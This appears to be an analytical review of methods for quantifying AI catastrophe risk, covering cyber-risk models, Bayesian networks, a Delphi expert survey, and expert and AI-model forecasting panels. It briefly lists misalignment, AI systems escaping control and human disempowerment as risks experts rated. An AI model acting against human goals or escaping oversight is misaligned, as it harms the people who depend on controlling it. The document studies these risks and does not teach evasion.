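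Once leading models reach the maximum score on a test, the method gives every later model the same estimate on the factors tied to that test, even if the later model is more capable. The estimates for "current AI" are also out of date. In the scenario where a large utility is sabotaged, the simulated experts judged that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated attacks, but that an AI able to solve the whole test probably could. Anyone using these risk models in late 2026 should probably start from the estimates for saturated tests and treat them as a minimum for AI ability. Participants in the 2026 workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues considered open-ended tests more promising, such as the simulated computer networks used by the UK's AI Security Institute.

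### A network for detecting a crossed threshold

Jackson and colleagues reviewed the thresholds that developers publish for dangerous hacking ability and found few numbers. One exception is Magic, a small developer whose threshold includes a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. Most developers use words such as "meaningful" or "significant" and treat each threshold as either met or not. The Berkeley group wants a regularly updated estimate of how close the world is to the threshold, with the reasons for it.

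Its tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is something uncertain and each arrow runs from a node to another that it influences. A node with arrows pointing into it has a conditional probability table, which gives its chances for every combination of its "parents". One of the group's illustrations concerns whether an employee opens a malicious email. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

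| Is the email convincing? | Does the filter work? | Chance that the employee opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | 3% |
| No | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 1% |

If half of the emails are convincing and the filter works 90% of the time, the employee opens 3.8% of them. If AI makes 90% of the emails convincing, the share rises to 5.3%. If the company then buys a filter that works 98% of the time, the share falls to 3.3%, below the original 3.8%.

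Defence nodes such as the filter are the clearest advantage over the SaferAI models, in which defences stay fixed. Evidence on phishing suggests that these nodes matter. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding's team in which 54% of people clicked on links in fully automated, personalised emails, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary emails. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. A model that included only the first result would overstate the risk, at least for organisations that can afford such a filter and install it properly.

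A network can also combine opinion with data, for instance by treating an expert's estimate as a small set of imaginary cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. An estimate of 20% might count as two successes in ten. If researchers then observe 15 successes in 40 real cases, the combined figure is 17 out of 50, or 34%. As real cases build up, the original opinion matters less.

The SaferAI team also draws its models as Bayesian networks, but they run only from test scores to harm. The Berkeley design is meant to run in both directions. An analyst could assume that the threshold has been crossed and infer the most likely causes, or change one node at a time to find which capability or defence matters most.

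### One update

Running a network backwards relies on Bayes' theorem. Suppose the analysts put the chance that AI has crossed the threshold at 5%. They then receive a piece of evidence, say a sharp rise in successful attacks by inexperienced criminals. They believe there would be a 60% chance of seeing this if the threshold had been crossed and a 10% chance if it had not. (All of these numbers are invented.)

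Of 1,000 hypothetical worlds that fit what the analysts knew beforehand, AI has crossed the threshold in 50, and the evidence appears in 30 of those. AI hasn't crossed it in the other 950, but the evidence also appears in 95 of those. The evidence therefore appears in 125 worlds, and AI has crossed the threshold in 30 of them, so the updated probability is 24%.

Although the evidence is six times as likely if the threshold has been crossed, the probability of a crossing is still below 50% because it started at only 5%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to about 65%. An analyst who counts another report of the same attacks as new evidence will become far too confident, because that report should not raise the probability at all. If the first piece of evidence had not appeared, the probability would have dropped from 5% to about 2%.

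The result also depends on probabilities that someone has to supply. If the chance of seeing the evidence without a crossed threshold were 30% instead of 10%, the updated probability would be under 10%. Jackson and colleagues say that no standard method exists for turning test results into such probabilities. SaferAI's questions to experts are one attempt to do this, and a future network could use the answers. Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative networks and published no complete set of numbers, so their approach has no findings to compare with SaferAI's.

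A numerical network also leaves some vagueness. The Berkeley group's sample threshold covers a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and someone still has to decide what counts as dramatic. The group concedes this and regards the level of intolerable risk as a choice for society.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Both approaches have trouble with correlated factors. Suppose an attack requires three steps, and a new AI model is equally likely to be good or bad at hacking. An attacker using it has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step if the model is good and a 10% chance if it is bad. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. But the whole attack has a 73% chance of success if the model is good and a 0.1% chance if it is bad, so the true figure is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

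The SaferAI method accounts for some of the dependence between steps. Experts give their estimates for an AI with stated test scores, which removes much of the shared uncertainty about how capable it is. They estimate each step's chance of success assuming the previous step has succeeded. In each round, the simulation draws all the values from one expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together. Some dependence is still left out, because two AI models with the same Cybench score may differ in ways that affect several steps at once.

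Estimating the correlations between parameters directly takes a lot of work. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45. The ransomware scenario has ten factors, and its experts already had to make 50 estimates. Touzet and colleagues suggest copulas, which are formulas that tie separate probability curves together, but a copula requires further estimates. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues warn that these may be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose, which they see as a reason to use fewer parameters.

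Arrows in a Bayesian network can represent the links, but each extra yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows in a node's table. The email example has two parents and four rows. A node with ten parents would have 1,024 rows, and experts would have to guess most of the values. Grouping the parents reduces the number of rows but loses some detail. Six parents feeding a single node need 64 rows, while two groups of three, each with its own summary node, need only 20 in total. The Berkeley group expects researchers to begin with small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions.

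### Attackers and defenders who react

The arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, so the network can't represent how attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. In the invented ransomware case, the success rate rises from 4% to 9%, so each attempt brings in more than twice as much money on average. That would probably attract more than ten new groups. It would also push companies and police to respond, which might lower the success rate again. The formula treats the four factors as separate, so it leaves out both reactions.

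The network cannot contain loops, but analysts can copy it for each month or year so that attacks in one period affect defences in the next. This adds many more parameters. Another option is agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many attackers and defenders making their own decisions. The simplest option is to keep a static model and rebuild it often. Rebuilding is harder than entering new test scores, because the model's structure can become outdated as well as its numbers. Some ransomware groups, for example, have moved from locking victims' files to only stealing them, which changes the steps of the attack. Workshop participants doubted that the field has the money and staff to keep up.

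### Checking a model without outcomes

Nobody can check a model of AI-assisted catastrophe against decades of past events, as insurers can with a flood model. The purpose of such a model is to help prevent the catastrophes that would provide the data.

Analysts can test the parts of these models that cover common events. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses barely change, the forecast has failed, which could not be shown for a forecast worded only as "significant". This is a real advantage of using numbers, at least for phishing and ransomware. The test is hard because estimates of losses vary widely and incident records rarely show whether the attackers used AI. Passing it would also provide little evidence about the model's accuracy for sabotage of a power grid, where the attackers and the size of the harm are so different.

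For the rest, Jackson and colleagues borrow validation methods from psychology, where researchers often measure things they can't observe directly. Analysts would ask whether the network matches what is known about real attacks, whether specialists find it sensible, whether it leaves out important variables, and whether its results agree with other measures of risk. They would also ask whether it could have predicted recent events. One candidate is a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work. But the people building the network already know about that campaign, so a fair test would need events that happen after they have finalized the numbers.

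Other checks test only the model's internal behaviour. If a large change in one input barely affects the result, an error in that input matters little. If the main drivers keep the same ranking when different experts supply the numbers, the model is stable. These checks can expose fragile estimates, but a model can pass both and still be wrong, for example because every expert shares the same mistaken belief.

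### Running several models side by side

Many workshop participants concluded that the field should stop looking for a single best model, partly because different decisions require different outputs. A regulator enforcing a threshold may want a cautious upper estimate. A company deciding which defence to buy needs only to rank its priorities correctly, and two models can produce the same ranking even when their dollar figures are far apart.

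The other reason is that disagreement between models helps researchers decide what to study next. Suppose one model holds defences constant and estimates $54 million, while another lets defenders respond and estimates $20 million. The gap shows how much the estimate depends on defenders' response. With little extra effort, researchers could also ask the same experts to estimate the total directly and compare their answer with the product of their separate estimates.

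Weather forecasters already combine models, sometimes weighting each one by its past accuracy. Jackson and colleagues cite this as a precedent, but forecasters learn every day which model was right. AI risk modellers have no outcomes to check their models against, so they would have to use equal weights or their own judgement. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they rely on the same sources. Five models that all use Cybench scores and estimates from Claude could agree closely because they share the same errors. For agreement to mean much, the models would need different tests, different experts and preferably different teams.

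## The Delphi study of 24 AI risks

SaferAI's human panel studied one kind of ransomware attack in detail. But for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts a few general questions about each of 24 risks, from biased decisions to weapons, which are the subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The core team works at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study.

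### Three rounds of answers

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, with names removed, and each expert can then change their answers. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to whoever is most senior. Experts who misread a question can correct themselves in a later round, so the remaining disagreement is more likely to be real.

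Saeri's team ran its rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 panellists completed all of them. Panellists saw charts of the other answers and a language model's summary of the comments, with the comments themselves underneath. Some changed their minds. One expert moved schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to risks from interacting AI agents after reading what others had written. Another kept rating governments and regulators "minimally responsible" for dealing with AI fraud, arguing that judges aren't responsible for crimes. Saeri and colleagues do not report how far the averages moved between rounds, so it is hard to say how much the exchange of views contributed to the results.

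The team invited 826 people from its own database and through referrals, and 163 of them took part. The rest of the panel came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Nine people worked at leading AI companies. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 people rated environmental harm, while 163 rated lack of transparency.

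### Five levels of harm

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years, up to September 2030. They did this twice. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The scale covers ten areas of harm, including these three:

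| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
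| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

An outcome is catastrophic if it reaches the top level in any one area, so a $100 billion loss counts even if nobody dies. The thresholds are 20,000 times California's for deaths and 100 times California's for financial loss.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the team ranked the risks by their average level, weighted by the points. This score is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. A risk certain to do "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. The first kills fewer than 100 people, while the second could well kill more than a million. The share of points on the top level is more informative.

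### The most severe risks

The first five rows below show the five risks with the highest severity scores. Misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values, is included for comparison.

| Risk | Experts who claimed knowledge of it | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
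| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | 125 | Below 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |

The top five risks are nearly tied on severity. They differ more in their chance of catastrophe, where misalignment ranks above false information. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe.

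Pragmatic mitigations lowered the severity score of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, three at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two at 11% (power centralization, and inequality and unemployment). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the chance of catastrophe fell most for some of the highest risks. These risks may be easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or they may have had further to fall. The last reason can't be the whole explanation, because power centralization started higher than competitive dynamics but fell by 7 points, compared with about 10. The experts apparently thought it would be easier to slow a race than to undo a concentration of power, but the intervals are so wide that the difference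 could be due to chance.

The panellists also had different policies in mind. One took pragmatic mitigation to include compulsory testing and controls on computing power. Another assumed that it would cover safety but not competition law, and so would do little about power centralization. The team deliberately kept its description of mitigation short, fearing that details such as a share of GDP would anchor people on figures that even experts struggle to interpret. As a result, the last column can't be used to estimate what any particular policy would achieve.

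All 272 experts also picked up to three risks that worried them most. 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common pick, and 24% chose power centralization, the second most common. Random picks would have given each risk at most 12.5%, so the panel favoured some risks but was far from agreement.

### Who is exposed and who should act

On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors are to each risk, and how responsible each actor is for dealing with it. They rated AI users and people affected by AI's decisions 4 or 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk, but gave the affected people only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI got 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk and usually 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also got 4 or 5 for responsibility on most risks. The experts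 rated companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable.

The panel agreed much more strongly at the top of the vulnerability scale than in the middle. The main test for consensus was whether 90% of answers fell within one point of the median. Ratings of "extremely vulnerable" passed 81% of the time, and ratings of "moderately vulnerable" only 14%. This was despite the test being easier for the middle ratings, since answers of 2, 3 and 4 are all within one point of 3, but only 4 and 5 are within one point of 5. The panel therefore does seem to have agreed about who is most exposed.

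The responsibility ratings are harder to interpret, because "responsible" combined who ought to act, who is able to act, and who contributes to the harm. One panellist, commenting on security flaws in AI systems, argued that the companies deploying a model control the relevant safeguards and that blaming its developer was a mistake. More evidence might settle who is exposed, but it might not settle who is responsible, because that dispute is partly moral.

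The panel considered information (which includes publishing and telecommunications), finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. Information companies face disinformation and loss of privacy, and banks face fraud. Health care scored 4 for privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Hotels and restaurants scored low, but their category also includes religious and civic organisations. One expert thought the low score hid these organisations' serious exposure and cited a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross, which compromised the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

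### A race as a risk of its own

The Delphi study lists competition as a separate risk, while most lists of AI dangers treat it as background. It defines the risk as developers or states racing for advantage and releasing unsafe systems as a result. This definition covers the race between countries, which PRA for AI struggles to include.

The vulnerability and responsibility ratings help explain why the panel was so concerned. A developer that delays a model to make it safer loses ground to its rivals, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. Saeri and colleagues add that the same pressure gives developers a reason to lobby for weak regulation, so the two groups with the most responsibility could fail together. One panellist was more hopeful, arguing that developers might set up a jointly owned insurer and police one another because they would all suffer from the backlash to an AI version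 of Three Mile Island. The same expert was less sure that anything similar would work between countries. The study rates races between developers and races between countries as a single risk, so its ratings can't show this difference.

A race can also cause a catastrophe only through something else, such as a cyberattack or a system that escapes control. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, calls it an "instrumental risk that creates other risks". The experts presumably also counted many of the catastrophes behind the 16.6% for a race under weapons, dangerous capabilities or misalignment.

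### Why the probabilities cannot be added

Other rows overlap too. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers people who use AI to do harm, while the dangerous capabilities category covers harm from the abilities themselves, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both, yet their supplement describes the categories as designed to be mutually exclusive. The Repository had assigned each listed risk to its most relevant category, which works for filing documents, but one disaster can still have several causes.

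The probabilities of the individual risks cannot be added to get the overall chance of catastrophe, because eighteen risks at 10% each would total 180%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they overlapped almost completely, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. The true overlap is unknown, so the study is consistent with almost any chance between these two, or a higher one. In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers say that nobody should combine the figures into one. The experts could have estimated the overall chance directly, but the team did not ask them to.

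### When ordinary losses count as a catastrophe

Several panellists wrote that scams or cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than $20 billion a year. They called $20 billion a year the catastrophic level, apparently because they had divided $100 billion by five years. On this reading, crime continuing at its present rate would meet the threshold without any disaster. Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 each lost a year's work, the cost would also be $100 billion, even in a future where most people were doing well.

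Fraud did not reach the top five, so most of the panel cannot have read the question this way. But the wording allowed this reading, so an unknown part of each percentage is the chance of large routine losses. The team had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks do more than $10 billion in damage every year. This change left losses between the two amounts without a level.

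The areas of harm also don't match each other well. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, but they say that any scale covering 24 risks will be imprecise and that fixing this one would take a separate Delphi study. They also leave the welfare of AI systems out of their main charts because none of the ten areas covers harm to an AI.

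This matters for the study's most prominent conclusion. In the press release, co-author Neil Thompson says that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks of 10% as intolerable. That is surely right for a million deaths, but much less obvious for $100 billion in losses spread over five years and thousands of companies.

The baseline is also uncertain. One panellist asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only harm that would not have happened without it. Vasco Grilo raised a similar point in a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the study. Grilo suggested that if experts gave similar probabilities for harm from any source as for harm from AI, AI might merely have become associated with existing dangers because it is now part of everything.

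### Whose opinion the average is

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried about it than other experts, and these volunteers rated the risks they had chosen to work on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. They reply that generalists could not have told 24 technical risks apart and that the survey's results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, though tournaments using a stricter definition of catastrophe have produced far lower figures. A factor of ten is a loose standard, since estimates of 2% and 20% would meet it.

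The panel is also not fully independent of other work in the field. Many panellists are among the paper's 188 co-authors, who include Malcolm Murray and Krystal Jackson, lead authors on the SaferAI and Berkeley work on cyber risk.

The 95% intervals in the table describe uncertainty about the average, and individual answers varied far more. With up to 120 people answering, the interval for dangerous capabilities implies a standard deviation of up to about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the 21.5% average. Since nobody can answer below zero, most of the panel probably gave figures below the average and a minority gave much higher ones. For example, if three-quarters of the experts said 5% and the rest said 71%, the average would be 21.5% even though nobody gave that answer. The team has published its data, so readers can compare this example with the actual answers.

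### Repeating the survey

The panellists answered in autumn 2025. One called it conservative to expect leading models to reliably complete 40- to 80-hour software tasks by 2030. At the growth rate METR measured up to February 2026, leading models would have passed 40 hours by summer 2026, but with a success rate of only about 50%.

Saeri and colleagues recommend repeating the survey to see how opinion changes as AI does. If the yearly risk is constant, a 21.5% chance over five years becomes about 17.6% over four, so a survey repeated a year later with the same end date should give a lower figure even if nothing has changed. A change in the panel could have a larger effect. In the example above, if the worried group shrank from a quarter of the panel to 15%, the average would fall from 21.5% to about 15% without anyone changing their mind. Surveying the same people each time would avoid this,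 provided they kept answering.

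## Repeated forecasts by experts and by AI models

The Delphi figures record one panel's views in autumn 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, has two projects that collect forecasts repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys a fixed group of people about AI. In the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), AI models make weekly forecasts about catastrophes.

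Both projects estimate the probability that an event of a stated size will happen by a stated date. Public estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster, are often vaguer. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) mocks the habit of making up such numbers and cites a tweet by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Readers can't tell from this figure how fast Hubinger expects AI to improve, or how much the estimate depends on that speed. LEAP's questions are meant to separate the expected speed of progress from its effect on the risk.

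### The panel and its scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts made up of highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also surveys the public and a group of superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Most were given that name for finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a contest run by an American intelligence research agency.

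The institute calls each survey a wave. The first went out in summer 2025, and the project should run for three years. Results are usually medians, so half the experts gave a higher answer and half a lower one. The median doesn't show how much the experts disagree, and they disagree a lot. In the first three waves, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

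Most waves bring new questions on a new subject, such as robotics or the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the organisers first returned to a question from Wave 1 in Wave 8, when they asked again about AI's effect on society by 2040. The catastrophe figures come from Wave 9, so they don't yet show a trend, but later waves could be compared with them.

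For many questions, panellists give conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a particular scenario for AI in 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A moderate scenario lies in between.

In 2025, the experts estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of the world. The average estimates were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. These figures are usually misread as the probabilities the experts gave each scenario, but an expert certain of moderate progress could still expect a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the averages as probabilities and changed the wording after readers objected.

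### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. These are the median expert's forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
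| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

In the forecasts, rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely for 2050 and 2100, and 12.5 times as likely for 2030. The institute summarizes the increase as roughly fivefold, which understates the 2030 ratio.

The larger ratio is less reliable because it divides one very small guess by another (0.08% is about one chance in 1,250). The median forecasts for slow and rapid progress may also come from different experts.

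In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected earlier accidents to lead to protective laws.

The experts also forecast catastrophes from any cause. Under rapid progress, their median forecast was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for catastrophes caused by AI. With no condition, the medians were 10% and 5%. Subtracting medians is crude, but it leaves about five percentage points for other causes in both cases. The panel apparently expected rapid progress to increase the risk from AI without much reducing other risks, such as pandemics. Some panellists doubted that anyone could separate AI catastrophes from others, because they found it hard to imagine one in which AI played no part.

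All three unconditional forecasts are closer to the slow row than to the rapid one, which suggests that the panel considered rapid progress by 2030 fairly unlikely. The panel has underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to doubt that judgment. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% by September 2026. The experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians using AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

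The conditions of the rapid scenario include physical work, so success in mathematics doesn't meet them. But a reader who now expects that scenario can use the panel's 5% for 2050 instead of its 2%, without asking the experts again.

### Smaller disasters

Wave 9 also covered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, it is as likely as not to happen by 2035.

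Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. That order differs from the Delphi panel's, which put weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks. The two results are compatible, because a faulty control system could easily kill 50 people but is much less likely to kill a million.

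Some of the other questions will have answers within a few years. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the experts expect $46 billion in 2031 under slow AI progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. The experts also forecast when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

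### Why LEAP and the Delphi study are so far apart

The Delphi panel estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by September 2030. LEAP's experts estimated a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind by the end of 2030, about one-seventieth of the panel's figure.

Different time horizons explain almost none of this, since the two forecast periods end three months apart. According to MIT Sloan, the Delphi team chose five years because it was near enough for grounded judgements but far enough away to include emerging risks. The horizon matters only when comparing the Delphi figures with LEAP's for 2050 or 2100.

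Different definitions of catastrophe explain much more of the gap between the two studies' forecasts. LEAP defines a catastrophe as roughly 800 million deaths. The Delphi study's definition can be met by a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or political collapse, and routine losses alone might reach the financial threshold. If AI progress is slow, LEAP's experts expect the FBI to record $25 billion in cybercrime losses in 2026. Five years at that rate would total $125 billion, although AI plays a part in only some of those losses.

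LEAP's question about smaller disasters gives a rough idea of how much the two studies' forecasts still differ when their definitions are closer. The LEAP experts gave a 25% chance of such an event by 2031. If that figure assumes the event happens at some point, as the 2035 figure does, their overall probability for 2031 is a quarter of 62%, or about 16%. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to just one category of risk, with the same financial threshold and a death threshold 20,000 times as high. Some of this difference still comes from wording, because LEAP asked about a single event while the Delphi study allowed for accumulated losses and political collapse. The rest probably comes from differences between the respondents and in how each team combined their answers.

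The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, while the Delphi panel probably leaned towards people already worried about AI. The Delphi team also reported averages instead of medians. In the previous section's example of a split panel, the average is 21.5% but the median is 5%. Neither team has asked the other's panel its own questions, which would be the cleanest way to measure how much the choice of panel affects the forecasts.

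### Weekly forecasts from four models

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) replaces the panel with AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it on 11 September 2026 with *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). According to that paper, AIRO uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with only one allowed per model family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

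The horizons run from six months to 2100. The models forecast catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity, human disempowerment, and the total harm from epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI at several levels of severity. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, a ratio of $2.2 million per death. The ratio of damage to deaths is $2 billion per death for LEAP's smaller disaster and $100,000 for the Delphi study's top level, so the three thresholds weigh damage against deaths very differently.

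These are the forecasts from 10 September 2026, with those of LEAP's experts for comparison:

| | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, catastrophe caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP, catastrophe caused by AI | | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, catastrophe from any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| LEAP, catastrophe from any cause | | | 4.2% | 10% |

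In the models' forecasts, the risk rises quickly, from 0.01% in the first year to an average of about 0.14% for each remaining year to the end of 2030.

The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. That median is the average of the middle two forecasts, so both must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5 was well below them.

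With so few models, replacing one can by itself change the median forecast. If the four forecasts were 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, replacing the model that forecast 7% with a new one that forecast 2% would lower the median from 6% to 3.5%, even if nothing had happened in the world that week. Developers release new models every few months, so anyone following the weekly figures would need to check the list of models before looking for a cause in the news. Running the old and new sets of models side by side for a few weeks would show how much of a change came from the switch.

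AIRO also links its risk forecasts to AI progress. Each model predicts the highest score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risks again assuming that progress beats or misses that prediction. The median prediction for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own range, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. This factor is much smaller than LEAP's 12.5, but the two measure different things, since AIRO's condition is a mild surprise over six months and LEAP compares two very different scenarios.

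### Parity with superforecasters

The main argument for listening to these models is their performance on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test of forecasting. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best of them, built by Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap of that size would be unremarkable between two equally good forecasters, though this does not prove that they are equal. Progress was again faster than forecasters had expected. In a LEAP wave published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to pass the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030, according to Good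 Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* because the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and answered once. They normally discuss questions and update their answers. The company also suspects that the AI systems rely on market prices, since one older model's answers had almost perfectly matched the prices in its instructions.

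*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used 423,396 forecasts to test whether forecasters improve on the market prices they are shown. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Answering 50% to every question scores 50, and copying the price would have scored 70.9. The baseline models lacked the search tools that AIRO's models have, so the comparison is a little unfair to AIRO, but AIRO's models have no heavily traded market in catastrophes to consult.

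The complaint that human scores are out of date is now much weaker. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which ten professionals and the ten best bots answered the same new questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too small a gap to distinguish from luck, compared with about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) also judged the bots to be close to the best humans. De Neufville is a skilled forecaster who had dismissed AI forecasting a year earlier and now works with a company that sells it.

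Parity on short-term questions therefore seems real. But most of the top systems are specialised, while AIRO uses general models. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models are about six months behind.

### From short-term questions to catastrophes

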